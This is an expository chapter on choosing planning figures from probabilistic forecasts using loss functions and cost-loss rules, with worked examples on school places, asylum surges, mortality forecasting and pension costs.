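The idea of choosing a planning figure by its expected loss entered demography in the 1950s. Coleman (2025), in *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions*, credits Muhsam with apparently the first use of such a loss function for a population forecast, in 1966. Hoem's *Levels of Error in Population Forecasts* (1973) lists an earlier paper by Muhsam in its references, published in 1956, on how planners can use alternative forecasts.

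As Hoem describes the proposal, the statistician supplies the probability distribution of the future population and each user supplies a loss function. The planning figure is the one that minimises the average loss:

R(ŷ) = ∫ L(ŷ, y) F(dy)

Here ŷ is the figure the user plans for, y is the population that results, L is the loss and F is the forecast distribution. Hoem calls the best ŷ the "risk-minimizing operative forecast". It differs between users because it depends on L as well as F. The critical ratio gives the solution when L is linear on both sides.

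Engineers took up the same idea. Sinha (1972), in *Statistical Decision in Forecasting Planning Data*, applied Bayesian decision theory to the county population forecasts needed for land-use and transport planning in southeastern Wisconsin. Sinha attached reliability values to projections made by different methods for different counties, and proposed a way to choose the design population using economic considerations, past experience and the available information. Sinha also examined how many sets of projections a county should consider, a question about the value of information.

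Hoem thought the approach sound in principle but premature in practice, partly because too little was known about births and migration to justify publishing probabilities, which would suggest a precision that forecasters did not have. An earlier example was Törnqvist's Finnish forecast of 1949, whose high and low series were meant to enclose the outcome with 80 per cent probability. By 1965, both births and total population had been above the upper limit in every year since 1950, although Törnqvist had prepared the forecast more thoroughly than most. Muhsam had argued that a vague guess at the distribution was good enough. The worked example partly supports Muhsam, since using a standard deviation of 50 instead of 80 still beat planning on the mean. But the distribution used in the example had the right centre, whereas the Finnish forecast was centred too low.

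This objection is much weaker now that forecasters can test the coverage of simulated intervals on past data. The calculation that Hoem expected to hand to consultants is also simple. With 2,000 simulated numbers of pupils, a planner who treats a missing place as three times as bad as an empty one sorts them from lowest to highest and takes the 1,500th. For a more complicated loss function, the planner calculates the average loss of each option over all 2,000 simulations and picks the option with the lowest.

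Hoem's point that schools serve for many years is harder to answer, because a planner has to consider the whole future path of the population and not a single date. If the costs of missing and empty places simply add up over the years, the rule changes only slightly, and the planner adds places until the average of F(Q) over all the years reaches the critical ratio. Suppose the town expects 1,000 pupils a year for ten years and then 900 a year for another ten, with a standard deviation of 80 throughout. At a cost ratio of 3 to 1, the best number of places is 1,015, compared with 1,054 for the first ten years alone. A peak that is expected to end therefore justifies fewer permanent places and strengthens the case for temporary ones. This is probably the best criticism of permanent building for the English cohorts born around 2012, though many of those places also replaced ones that authorities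 had removed.

The simple version fails when the town can revise its decision later. If it can extend the school in year five, the value of waiting depends on how much the planner will learn from the first five years about the next fifteen. The planner then needs complete trajectories, because separate distributions for each year do not show how outcomes in different years are related.

Hoem's remaining objection was that few users of official forecasts could say what their loss function was, and that ministries would have to state public preferences more exactly than governments had been willing to. Hoem compared the loss function to the welfare function in economics, which nobody has managed to write down but which has been a fruitful idea. Likewise, nobody has an agreed price for a crowded classroom in England, but the calculation shows that it would have to be tens of thousands of pounds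 per child before a margin above the mean pays off. Whether people with opposed interests can ever agree on such costs comes up again with whaling quotas.

### One forecast for many users

A statistical office publishes one forecast for users with different costs, and a single figure tuned to one user can serve another worse than the mean would. Suppose a company that rents out temporary classrooms uses the same forecast of 1,000 pupils, and an idle classroom place costs it three times as much as a missed order. Its critical ratio is 0.25 and its best figure is 946. If the office published 1,054 because that suits the education authority, the company's expected cost would be 210 units, about twice the minimum of 102. If the office published the mean of 1,000, the company's expected cost would be 128.

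Fildes and Makridakis (1988), in *Forecasting and loss functions*, considered it impractical to match a forecasting method to one loss function, because any forecast has many uses. Coleman looked for a loss function that could compare forecasts for many areas at once, such as all counties. In the simplest version, the loss is the absolute error raised to one power, multiplied by the actual population raised to a negative power, so an error of 500 people counts for more in a village than in a city. Coleman estimates the two powers by asking a decision-maker how acceptable various errors would be. The method treats errors in either direction as equally bad. Coleman admits that this assumption is not harmless, and it would be wrong for schools. Coleman sees no general way to merge the preferences of decision-makers who disagree, and suggests checking whether different loss functions rank the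 forecasts in the same order.

The forecasts that score best may well not be the most useful for a decision. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues, 2026) examines forecasts of how severe an influenza season would be. A health authority can prepare at a cost C or risk a loss L, and it should prepare if the probability of a severe season is above C/L. The same rule applies to adding one school place, with C as the cost of an empty place and L as the cost of a missing place plus the cost of an empty one. Gerlee and colleagues found no clear relationship between how the models ranked on a standard score and how much money they would have saved, and the most useful model changed with C/L. The standard scores penalise forecasts equally for being too high or too low by the same amount, but the two errors cost the authority different amounts.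 The study covers only a handful of seasons, one of them severe, so it is better evidence about the scores than about which influenza model to trust.

Hoem also disliked a single published series because, if all planners build for the same figure and it is too low, shortages appear everywhere at once. If planners' expectations differed somewhat, shortages would be less likely to coincide. Publishing three series does not achieve this. The Swedish statistical office found that long discussions with users "always" ended in the choice of the middle one, and it eventually published only that one. The US Census Bureau settled on four series so that there would be no middle one, and Norway did the same.

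If the statistical office publishes a distribution, it does not need to know each user's costs. Users can work out their own critical ratio and read off the matching quantile. Loss functions of the same kind have since been applied to migration, where the costs are at least as unequal. The English pupil projections, however, still come as a principal path and variants without probabilities, so a local authority that wants the 75th percentile cannot find it there. Publishing just a median with 50, 80 and 95 per cent intervals would give the best choice for users whose costs are equal or differ by a factor of 3, 9 or 39 in either direction.

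## Asylum applications, unequal costs and warnings

A government that has to house asylum seekers cannot count next year's applicants the way a school planner can count children already born, because the applicants still live abroad and many do not yet know that they will leave. In the foreword to Bijak's *From Uncertainty to Policy* (2024), a guide to migration scenarios, Raftery cites an estimate that migration accounts for 74 per cent of the uncertainty about Germany's future population, and fertility and mortality for the other 26. The Norwegian forecast was also most wrong about migration. Yet demographers have worked out how to use forecasts in decisions more explicitly for migration than for births or deaths.

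### How the planning figure moves with the costs

Bijak presented the analysis at a conference in Lisbon, in a paper printed in Eurostat's *Work session on demographic projections* (2010). A longer version followed as *Dealing with Uncertain Forecasts* (2011), a chapter of Bijak's book on European migration. The example is an invented forecast of the number of immigrants, M, of the kind that a random walk gives when the data series is short and the priors are vague:

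3 × (ln M − 11) follows a t distribution with 10 degrees of freedom

A t distribution looks like a normal one but has heavier tails, so extreme outcomes are more likely. The median forecast is exp(11) = 59,874 immigrants, and the 80 per cent interval runs from about 37,900 to 94,600.

Bijak uses the same straight-line costs as in the school example, so the best planning figure is again the quantile at the critical ratio. If underestimating immigration costs twice as much per person as overestimating it, the figure is 69,448. If overestimating costs twice as much, it is 51,620. The formula also gives the figures for more lopsided costs:

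| Cost of underestimating by one person, relative to overestimating by one | Critical ratio | Planning figure |
|---|---|---|
| One ninth | 0.10 | 37,900 |
| Half | 0.33 | 51,620 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 59,874 |
| 2 times | 0.67 | 69,448 |
| 9 times | 0.90 | 94,600 |
| 19 times | 0.95 | 109,600 |
| 99 times | 0.99 | 150,400 |

Raising the cost ratio from 1 to 2 adds about 9,600 people to the planning figure, while raising it from 9 to 19, also roughly a doubling, adds 15,000. The figure is therefore more sensitive to the cost ratio in the tail of the distribution, where the forecaster has the least evidence.

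Bijak points out that the forecast's heavy tails leave it with no best figure under squared loss, or under the linear-exponential loss from the school example. The probability of a huge M falls too slowly to offset the loss it would cause, so the average loss is infinite whatever figure the planner chooses.

Under squared loss the problem is mostly a technicality. The best figure is about 64,200 whether the planner rules out more than a million immigrants or sets the limit at the population of the world. Under linear-exponential loss the problem is serious. With b = 0.0001, a shortage of 20,000 places is about six times as bad as one of 10,000, and the best figure is about 840,000 if the limit is one million immigrants and about 1.8 million if it is two million. The recommendation depends almost entirely on an arbitrary limit, not on the forecast. Bijak takes from Taleb, a critic of conventional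 risk models, the general rule that statistical decision theory fails when heavy-tailed distributions are combined with nonlinear losses. Bijak's own forecasts of migration rates have heavy tails, according to the notes to *Dealing with Uncertain Forecasts*.

Quantiles avoid the problem, and Bijak adds that forecast users can state linear costs more easily than complicated ones. As in Muhsam's proposal, the users have to supply those costs. A country whose rules are too strict loses the skills of people who would have come, while rules that are too lax can strain public services.

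A quantile is only as reliable as the distribution it comes from. In 2003 Dustmann and colleagues forecast immigration to the United Kingdom after the European Union's enlargement, with very narrow intervals. Actual immigration was more than ten times their forecast, partly because their model assumed that migration would keep fluctuating around a stable level. Even under Bijak's much wider hypothetical forecast, the probability of a tenfold underestimate is only about 1 in 50,000, so no plausible cost ratio would have led a planner to choose a figure that high.

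### The cost-loss rule

Often the decision is whether to prepare for a surge at all. The influenza rule of C/L assumes that preparation avoids the whole loss, but a surge of asylum seekers costs money even when the agency is ready for it. Suppose that preparing costs C, that a surge costs L if the agency has not prepared, and that it still costs R if the agency has. If p is the probability of a surge, the expected costs are:

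with preparation: C + p × R

without preparation: p × L

Preparing is cheaper when C + pR is less than pL, which gives the rule:

prepare if p > C / (L − R)

Suppose an agency can rent spare buildings and train extra staff for €20 million. A surge in asylum applications would cost €100 million in emergency accommodation without these preparations and €20 million with them. The threshold probability, above which preparing costs less on average, is the cost of preparing divided by the loss it avoids, or 20 / (100 − 20) = 0.25. If the probability of a surge is 0.3, preparing costs 20 + 0.3 × 20 = €26 million on average and waiting costs €30 million. If the probability is 0.1, preparing costs €22 million and waiting costs €10 million.

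If the costs justify acting at a probability of 0.3, the agency is right to act on every such warning, even though seven in ten will be false. A minister who has twice paid for empty buildings may still object, which is a reason to agree on the costs and the resulting threshold before the first warning.

The rule assumes that preparations take effect in time. Recruiting and training staff usually takes at least a few weeks, and EU law requires authorities to process an asylum claim within six months. If the warning comes when people are already queuing, preparing saves much less than €80 million, which raises the threshold.

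### Detecting a change in the monthly numbers

In *Toward an early warning system for monitoring asylum-related migration flows in Europe*, Napierała, Hilton and colleagues tried to detect changes in the usual level of migration as early as possible, instead of forecasting its size. They used a method that factories developed in the 1950s to spot production faults, and applied it to monthly asylum applications from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and to detections of irregular border crossings from Frontex, its border agency.

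The method begins with a quiet period, whose average and standard deviation define normal conditions. Each new month then receives a score:

score = number of applications − average − k

The constant k is an allowance for ordinary fluctuations. The monitor adds up the scores, but never lets the total fall below zero:

total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + score)

It raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. Napierała and colleagues set k at one standard deviation and h at 2.5. Suppose a country normally has 1,000 applications a month with a standard deviation of 200, so that k is 200 and h is 500:

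| Applications | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | −100 | 0 |
| 1,300 | +100 | 100 |
| 1,450 | +250 | 350 |
| 1,500 | +300 | 650 (alarm) |

Three high months in a row trigger the alarm here, although no single month is extraordinary. A single month with more than 1,700 applications would also trigger it. Mathematicians proved in 1986 that, for a given rate of false alarms, this rule has the shortest expected delay in detecting a change under the worst possible conditions before it.

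Napierała and colleagues chose k and h by simulating a million series in which nothing changed. Half of these ran for at least 498 months, about 41 years, before a false alarm, and 95 per cent ran for at least 39 months. If real surges from a given country begin once in ten years and the monitor detects them all, about 86 per cent of alarms would be genuine. This is above the 25 per cent threshold of the agency described above, so it should act on every alarm.

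That calculation probably overstates the method's reliability. The simulated months are independent draws from a normal distribution, whereas asylum applications in one month resemble those of the month before, which makes runs of high months more likely to occur by chance. If false alarms came once in three years, only 23 per cent of alarms would be genuine and the agency should ignore the alarms. The number of alerts also depends on the limit chosen. With weekly Italian data, a limit of one standard deviation produced nine alerts and a limit of two produced four.

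Some alarms do not reflect a change in migration. The figures count an application on the day an authority formally accepts it, so they drop in weeks with public holidays and jump the week after. When more people arrive than the staff can handle, the number of applications depends on the size of the workforce. Greece registered about 4,000 applications a month in the first half of 2016. In June it began to pre-register people on the mainland, and within a month it found 15,500 more who had not yet been able to apply.

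Greece also shows how much depends on the quiet period. The weekly Greek series began only in October 2015, when numbers were already high, so the monitor treated a crisis as normal and raised its first alarm in February 2016. With monthly data and 2008–2013 as the quiet period, the alarm would have come in January 2015, and with border detections a few months earlier still. For five nationalities across the whole European Union, the first alarms were:

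| Nationality | Applications | Border detections |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | January 2014 | December 2014 |
| Syria | February 2014 | May 2014 |
| Ukraine | February 2014 | September 2016 |
| Nigeria | May 2014 | July 2014 |
| Iraq | July 2014 | March 2015 |

The paper's text reports no alarm for Ukraine in the border data, but its table gives the date above. An alternative method, which compares a weighted average of recent months with the normal range, gave the same month in eight of the ten cases.

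The application data gave earlier alarms than the border data for every nationality, partly because people already living in Europe apply when conditions at home get worse, and others arrive legally. Venezuelans can enter most of the European Union without a visa, and border guards detained only eight of them for irregular crossing between 2009 and 2019. A monitor using border data would never have detected their growing numbers, while one using applications raised an alarm in May 2015.

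The Syrian alarm of February 2014 came more than a year before arrivals peaked in 2015. But an alarm in the first or second month of monitoring mainly shows that applications were already above their 2008–2013 level, and does not indicate whether they will rise by half or tenfold. Napierała and colleagues did not compare their alarms with an independent list of surges, so they report a simulated rate of false alarms but no rate of missed surges. They describe the choice of threshold as ultimately a political decision, since it sets the balance between false alarms and missed surges.

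### Six months' notice for Syria and Ukraine

To give early warning, the models in *Could we have seen it coming?* (Barker and Bijak, 2023) estimate the probability of a surge in asylum applications in a given month from information available six months earlier. The candidate predictors included trade and exchange rates, counts of protests and fighting from a database of world news, and Google searches in Arabic, Russian and Ukrainian for words such as "asylum" and "goodbye". Barker and Bijak chose among these with LASSO, a procedure that drops predictors that add little.

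Forecasting surges in asylum applications first requires defining a surge. One definition for Syria counted a month as a surge if applications were more than 50 per cent higher than a year before, had grown by more than 50 per cent at least once in the previous twelve months, exceeded a limit based on two standard deviations of the preceding year, and numbered more than 300. Changing any of these conditions can change which months count as surges, and therefore the model's score.

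*From Uncertainty to Policy* includes a chapter in which Barker and Bijak report a similar exercise, with current and three-month-old indicators, a different definition of a surge and a warning whenever the probability exceeds 0.75. The results of the two exercises look very different:

| Exercise | Months in a surge | Warned | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria, six months ahead, 2023 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 5 |
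| Ukraine, six months ahead, 2023 | 36 | 33 | 3 | 23 |
| Syria, 2024 | 29 | 8 | 21 | 4 |
| Ukraine, 2024 | 17 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The first two rows show the models that missed the fewest surges. The 2023 paper has several models for each country. Its least successful six-month model for Syria missed 4 of 34 surge months and gave 11 false alarms.

The 2023 figures almost certainly overstate what the models could do in practice. Barker and Bijak report no test on months kept out of the fit. One Ukrainian model has about thirty predictors, including searches for "bitcoin", but the data contain only two Ukrainian crises, and the second had barely begun when the series ended. Two of the models give high probabilities for February 2022, the month of the Russian invasion, based on data from August 2021. But the researchers estimated these models after the invasion, from data that included it, so nobody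 could have calculated those probabilities in August 2021. Most of the Syrian surge months fall in one run from 2011 to late 2015, and a warning in the middle of a run gives a planner little new information. In the foreword, Raftery says an important next step is to test the models on data outside the fit, covering both crises that happened and crises that did not.

The 2024 figures are less flattering but more useful, because the cost-loss rule can show what they are worth. The models were right in 83 per cent of months for Syria and 89 per cent for Ukraine. A forecaster who never issued a warning would have been right in 80 and 88 per cent. For the agency with the €20 million preparations, treating each month as a separate decision, the costs in millions of euros (leaving out the €20 million that a surge costs in any case) would have been:

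| Policy | Syria | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Never prepare | 2,320 | 1,360 |
| Always prepare | 2,880 | 2,940 |
| Follow the warnings | 1,920 | 1,020 |
| Perfect foresight | 580 | 340 |

Following the warnings saves about a quarter of what perfect foresight would save for Syria and about a third for Ukraine. An agency with these costs should use a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.75, which would catch more of the 30 missed months but produce more false alarms.

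A threshold of 0.75 would be right for an agency whose preparations cost €60 million. Following the warnings costs that agency €2,400 million for Syria and €1,620 million for Ukraine, more than never preparing, because the probabilities were too high. A surge occurred in only 16 of the 27 cases (59 per cent) in which the models gave it a probability above 0.75. With so few cases, the shortfall could be partly chance, but the cost-loss rule needs calibrated probabilities, and these models have not been shown to provide them.

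The thresholds in the 2023 paper are based on statistical criteria, not costs. One criterion maximises the number of correctly classified months, which treats a false alarm and a missed surge as equally bad. Another minimises false alarms relative to correct alarms and gives a threshold above 0.9 for Syria, which would suit only an agency whose preparations cost more than nine tenths of the loss they avoid.

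### Wars and policies that no model has seen

A more basic objection is that the largest movements of refugees follow from events unlike any in the data. Bijak's Eurostat paper draws on Makridakis and Taleb, who argue that conventional forecasting goes wrong by assuming that the future will resemble the past and that events are independent. A war can violate both assumptions, since it drives people out of one country and changes the policies of its neighbours.

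In the first four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, for example, some 7.5 million people crossed the country's borders, according to a United Nations estimate that Barker and Bijak quote. The European Union gave Ukrainians the right to stay and work without applying for asylum individually. The number of asylum applications, which the models above are all built to predict, therefore stopped measuring how many people needed somewhere to live, and even a perfect forecast of it would have been a poor guide for planning reception.

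One response is to plan for the worst case using the minimax rule, which means choosing the action whose largest possible loss is smallest. Suppose 60,000 people will come in an ordinary year and 400,000 if a war breaks out nearby, and each missing place costs twice as much as an empty one. The minimax choice is about 287,000 places, whether the chance of war is one in two or one in a thousand. In an ordinary year, about 227,000 of them would stand empty. Bijak rejects minimax as a general rule because it gives priority to the worst case and ignores information about how likely that case is. Bijak finds more promise in decisions whose expected loss changes little across a range of plausible prior distributions, but notes that mathematicians can find such decisions only for some classes of priors.

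Another response is to use scenarios, each of which describes one possible future in enough detail to test a plan against it, without claiming to know its probability. *From Uncertainty to Policy* argues for them because probabilities become less reliable at long horizons, as forecasters grow less sure that the model still holds, and the intervals become too wide to be informative. Bijak's Eurostat paper mentions ten years as a plausible limit for forecasts of immigration to seven European countries. Scenarios can also use a fitted model without relying on its probabilities. For instance, Barker and Bijak calculate how a sudden jump in immigration would affect employment and other labour market figures.

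Scenarios without probabilities have the same weakness as the high and low variants of population projections, because a user cannot tell how much to spend on preparing for each one. The cost-loss rule partly solves this. Suppose a contingency plan, with agreements to convert buildings and a list of trained volunteers, costs €5 million and would save €500 million if war broke out in a neighbouring country. The plan is worth having if the chance of such a war during its lifetime is above 1 per cent. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 3 or 15 per cent may still agree that it is above 1 per cent. Their disagreement would not affect the decision on the €20 million preparations either, because both estimates are below the 25 per cent threshold.

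This works for cheap measures with large benefits, such as reserves, backup plans and laws prepared in advance. The European Union could respond quickly to the Ukrainian emergency because it already had a directive on temporary protection, adopted in 2001 and never used before. The method cannot settle the decision when the threshold falls in the middle of the experts' range. It also covers only futures that somebody has thought of. In their chapter, Barker and Bijak therefore urge planners to "dare to think the unthinkable" and to consider a conflict that spreads into the European Union.

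## Death rates and pension costs

Death rates change much more smoothly than asylum applications, but errors in forecasting them last longer. A fund that promises a pension to a woman of 65 may still be paying it thirty years later, and it has to decide now how much to set aside. To do that, it needs a forecast of the death rate at every age above 65 for each of the next thirty or forty years.

### The Lee–Carter model

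In 1992 Lee and Carter proposed a model that reduces all these forecasts to one number per year. Ševčíková, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Age-Specific Mortality and Fertility Rates for Probabilistic Population Projections*, write it as:

log m_x(t) = a_x + b_x × k(t) + error

m_x(t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a_x is the average of its logarithm over past years. The index k(t) is the overall level of mortality in year t, the same for all ages. The factor b_x measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds to the index. If b_x is 0.02 and k falls by 1, the death rate at that age falls by about 2 per cent.

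Here is an invented record with only two ages and three years:

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log death rate at 65 | −4.0 | −4.3 | −4.6 |
| Log death rate at 85 | −2.0 | −2.1 | −2.2 |
| Index k | 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The averages are −4.3 at age 65 and −2.1 at age 85. Subtracting them leaves departures of 0.3, 0 and −0.3 at 65 and 0.1, 0 and −0.1 at 85. Adding the two ages' departures gives k = 0.4, 0 and −0.4. Fitting a line to each age's departures against k gives b = 0.75 at 65 and 0.25 at 85. Doubling every b and halving every k would produce the same death rates, so the forecaster requires the b values to add up to 1 and the k values to add up to 0.

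To forecast, Lee and Carter let k follow a random walk with drift. The estimated drift is the last k minus the first, divided by the number of steps, which gives −0.4 per decade in the example. In 2020 k would be −0.8 and the log death rates would be −4.9 and −2.3, so 0.7 per cent of 65-year-olds and 10 per cent of 85-year-olds would die that year. Because the drift depends only on the first and last years, a bad influenza winter in the last year makes past progress look slower than it was, and the forecast repeats that error every year.

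### Uncertainties missing from the original intervals

Lee and Carter's method works in two steps, as the older fertility forecasts did. It first estimates a, b and k from the table of death rates, then fits the random walk to k as if k were measured data. The width of its intervals comes mainly from future shocks to k. The simplest version leaves out errors in a and b, the error term at each age, and uncertainty about the drift. *Assessing excess mortality in times of pandemics* calls this systematic underestimation of uncertainty the model's major problem.

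The size of the omission depends on the horizon. Suppose that at one age the yearly shocks to k move the log death rate by a standard deviation of 0.02, that the error term at that age has a standard deviation of 0.03, and that the forecaster estimates the drift from 30 yearly changes. Applying the variance formula for a random walk with drift gives these standard deviations for the forecast log death rate:

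| Years ahead | Shocks to k only | Plus error at that age | Plus uncertain drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.079 |
| 25 | 0.100 | 0.104 | 0.139 |
| 40 | 0.126 | 0.130 | 0.196 |

A one-year-ahead interval based on k alone is a little over half as wide as it should be because it ignores the error specific to each age. A forty-year-ahead interval is about two-thirds as wide as it should be, almost entirely because it ignores uncertainty in the drift. Errors in the drift matter most to a pension fund because they have the same direction at every age and grow every year, whereas errors at single ages largely cancel over thirty years of a pensioner's life.

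Pedroza (2006), in *A Bayesian Forecasting Model*, estimated the path of k and all the parameters together, using Markov chain Monte Carlo to draw them from their joint posterior distribution. The model treats k as an unobserved quantity that follows the random walk, and the death rates as noisy measurements of it. Pedroza used death rates of American men from 1959 to 1989 to forecast 1990–1999, and compared the forecasts with the actual rates. According to Fung, Peters and Shevchenko (2015), in *A State-Space Estimation of the Lee-Carter Mortality Model*, the prediction intervals were "materially wider" than those of the two-step method. *Bayesian Demographic Modeling and Forecasting*, which extends the Lee–Carter model for American data, also found that parameter uncertainty is important for long-run forecasts.

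Fung and colleagues describe the algorithm for a similar model. In each round, it first holds the parameters fixed and works through the years in order, predicting each k from the year before and correcting the prediction with that year's death rates. It then draws a complete path of k, working backwards from the last year. Next, it holds that path fixed and draws new values for a, b, the drift and the two variances. To forecast, it extends the path of k from each saved draw into the future.

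In five rich countries, including the United States and Japan, Lee–Carter forecasts systematically underestimated later life expectancy, a bias that wider intervals would not correct. One reason is that the model keeps b, the relative speed of mortality decline at each age, constant over time. In countries with low mortality, the decline has slowed at younger ages and accelerated at older ones, so a constant b understates the gains among pensioners. Ševčíková and colleagues let b change as life expectancy rises from 80 to 102, which shifts more of the projected decline to old age.

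### A ceiling on gains in life expectancy

The Lee–Carter method needs death rates by age for at least three periods, and many countries lack them. Raftery, Chunn and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries*, therefore forecast life expectancy directly. Their method resembles the fertility model of the United Nations:

life expectancy(next) = life expectancy + expected gain + shock

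The expected five-year gain in life expectancy depends on its current level. In the pattern the United Nations used for a typical country, male life expectancy rises over five years by 1.8 years from a level of 40, 2.4 from 55, 1.8 from 65, 0.7 from 75 and 0.4 from 85. Progress is fastest while countries are bringing infectious diseases under control, and it slows once most deaths come from heart disease and cancer. Each country has its own six parameters, drawn from a shared world distribution. One of them, z, is the five-year gain that a country approaches at high life expectancy.

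Raftery and colleagues gave most parameters vague priors, but they restricted z to between 0 and 1.15 years. The upper limit comes from research on the highest national life expectancy in the world, which has risen in almost a straight line since the mid-nineteenth century. For men the slope is 1.11 years per five-year period, and 1.15 is the upper end of its 99.9 per cent confidence interval. They reasoned that no country's life expectancy can rise faster than this maximum for very long.

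In the forecast for Japanese men, life expectancy rises from 79 in 2005–2010 to a median of 95.2 in 2095–2100, with an 80 per cent interval from 90.3 to 99.2. At the maximum long-run gain that z allows, 1.15 years per five-year step, life expectancy would reach 79 + 18 × 1.15 = 99.7 after the 18 steps, which is close to the upper limit of the interval. Only favourable random shocks can take a trajectory much higher, and the interval extends 4.9 years below the median but only 4.0 above it. If medical progress raised the gain to 1.5 years per step, life expectancy would reach 106, but the model gives this outcome practically no probability.

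The ceiling is less cautious than a 99.9 per cent interval suggests, because the interval measures how precisely 150 years of data determine the past slope, not the chance that the slope will change. Later research, however, suggests slower progress, if anything. The estimated average of z was 0.84, and another study put the gain in countries with low mortality at 0.75. The ceiling is therefore reasonable for the middle of the distribution but questionable for the tail, where a pension fund is most exposed.

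Forecasts differ in how much uncertainty they attach to future life expectancy. One forecast for Japanese men in 2045–2050 has an 80 per cent interval 4.3 years wide, while the European forecast for Norwegian men in 2049 had one 8.9 years wide.

Raftery and colleagues tested their model by fitting it to data from 1950–1995 and forecasting the next ten years in 158 countries. The average error was 1.07 years, compared with 1.86 for the United Nations' older method. The 95 per cent intervals contained 92 per cent of outcomes, and the 80 per cent intervals contained 82 per cent. These results are good evidence for the model over short horizons. The ceiling hardly matters over ten years, because it allows a long-run gain of up to 2.3 years in that time. No test on past data can show whether the ceiling is right for 2100.

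The official probabilistic projections of 2014 used the model for all countries, with adjustments for those with severe HIV epidemics. To obtain death rates by age, Ševčíková and colleagues use the Lee–Carter equation in reverse. For each simulated life expectancy, they search for the value of k(t) at which the death rates from a_x + b_x × k(t) produce that life expectancy.

### The price of a pension at 65

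An annuity is a contract that pays a fixed sum every year until the holder dies. Its fair price today is:

price = Σ (value today of €1 paid in year t) × (probability of being alive in year t)

Fung and colleagues calculated annuity prices for Australian women, using death rates at ages 60–100 from 1975 to 2011. They assumed an interest rate of 3 per cent, one payment at the end of each year and enough annuity holders for differences in individual lifespans to average out. Each simulated future of death rates gives one price. For a 65-year-old woman receiving at most 30 payments, the median price was 15.64 per unit of yearly income and the 97.5th percentile was 16.22. If prices follow a normal distribution above the median, the 95th percentile is 16.13.

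The table applies these prices to a pension of €10,000 a year. The shares of women alive follow from the prices. The totals differ slightly from the sums because of rounding.

| Age at payment | Cost if nobody died | Alive, median | Cost, median | Alive, 95th percentile | Cost, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66–70 | €45,700 | 98% | €44,900 | 98% | €45,000 |
| 71–75 | €39,400 | 94% | €36,900 | 94% | €37,200 |
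| 76–80 | €33,900 | 87% | €29,600 | 89% | €30,300 |
| 81–85 | €29,200 | 77% | €22,400 | 81% | €23,500 |
| 86–90 | €25,100 | 60% | €15,000 | 66% | €16,500 |
| 91–95 | €21,600 | 35% | €7,600 | 41% | €8,900 |
| Total | €194,900 | | €156,400 | | €161,300 |

If women live as long as in the 95th percentile, the pension costs €4,900 more, or 3.1 per cent. More than half of the difference comes from payments after age 85. The calculation stops at age 95, so the difference would be larger for a true lifetime pension. It would also be larger at lower interest rates, because a euro due in thirty years costs 41 cents today at 3 per cent interest and 74 cents at 1 per cent.

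A fund cannot remove the risk behind this three per cent by taking on more members. Suppose that the value of one woman's payments has a standard deviation of 4.5 units because nobody knows when she will die. This individual uncertainty gives the average cost per woman a standard deviation of 0.45 among 100 women and 0.045 among 10,000. Uncertainty about death rates in general gives the average cost a standard deviation of about 0.3 in both cases, because it affects all the women together. A fund with 10,000 such pensions that had planned for the median would be €49 million short at the 95th percentile. For women of 80, Fung and colleagues calculate that if survival follows the 97.5th percentile, the shortfall on 10,000 annuities of $20,000 a year is $67 million.

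*Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries (2025)* calculated intervals for annuity prices in 24 countries and found noticeably more uncertainty for Iceland and less for Hungary. Iceland has only a few hundred thousand people, so chance variation in the number of deaths makes the trend in its death rates harder to estimate.

The price distribution is nearly symmetric, with the 2.5th percentile 0.61 below the median and the 97.5th percentile 0.58 above it, but a shortage does more harm than a surplus. If members die earlier than forecast, the fund keeps the surplus and can lower contributions, so the harm is mainly that someone could have used the money sooner. If members live longer, the fund discovers the shortage when they are in their eighties and cannot go back to work, and the employer that promised the pensions may no longer exist. If a euro of shortage is 19 times as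 bad as a euro of surplus, the critical ratio is 0.95 and the fund should set aside €161,300 per member.

### Social Security's simulations

Public pension systems face the same uncertainty on a larger scale. The American Social Security system pays most benefits from the current year's payroll taxes and covers the gap from the reserves in two trust funds. The funds' Trustees publish a central projection with a low-cost and a high-cost scenario. Since 2003 they have also published simulations, because the scenarios have no probabilities attached. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) contains 5,000 simulations.

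Each simulation varies fertility, mortality, several kinds of immigration and emigration, inflation, wages, unemployment, interest rates and disability. Since 2021, in addition to yearly shocks, each simulation has used its own randomly drawn average levels for the key variables throughout the 75 years. This adds the kind of parameter uncertainty that Pedroza's model includes for mortality.

The reserves run out by 2034 in half of the simulations, and between 2032 and 2039 in 95 per cent of them. The law does not allow the funds to borrow, so they could pay only what current income covers once the reserves run out. Longevity has little effect on a date so close, but it matters more for the system's cost 75 years ahead, which has a median of 20.5 per cent of taxable wages. The uncertainty about that cost is also lopsided, with the upper end of the 95 per cent range about 1.8 times as far from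 the median as the lower end.

The Trustees note that the model holds labour force participation, retirement, marriage and divorce rates at their assumed paths. It also includes only the kinds of change seen in the historical data, which for some variables go back only about 25 years. Many experts expect larger shifts, so the Trustees warn that "the true range of uncertainty might be larger than indicated". They add that the results depend on how strongly the variables move together.

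The Trustees design each equation so that, without random variation, it reproduces their central assumption. The centre of the distribution is therefore a judgement, like the long-run mean in the early United Nations fertility model. For births, the Social Security Administration (2026) assumes that completed family size will fall below 2.00 for women born after 1989 and settle at 1.75. If it settles at 1.5 instead, there will be fewer workers to pay for each pensioner, and the simulations allow for this only to the extent that the averages they draw at random fall that low.

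Past reports provide a rough check on the current simulations. According to the same agency, the projected depletion date ranged from 2029 to 2042 in the reports from 1991 to 2026, a span of 13 years compared with 7 in the simulations. Some of the extra width is expected, because the early projections were made forty years ahead and the latest only eight. But the simulations also assume that Congress will not change the law. A July 2025 law reduced the income tax that pensioners pay on their benefits, and part of that tax goes to the trust funds.

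### The 99.5 per cent rule for insurers

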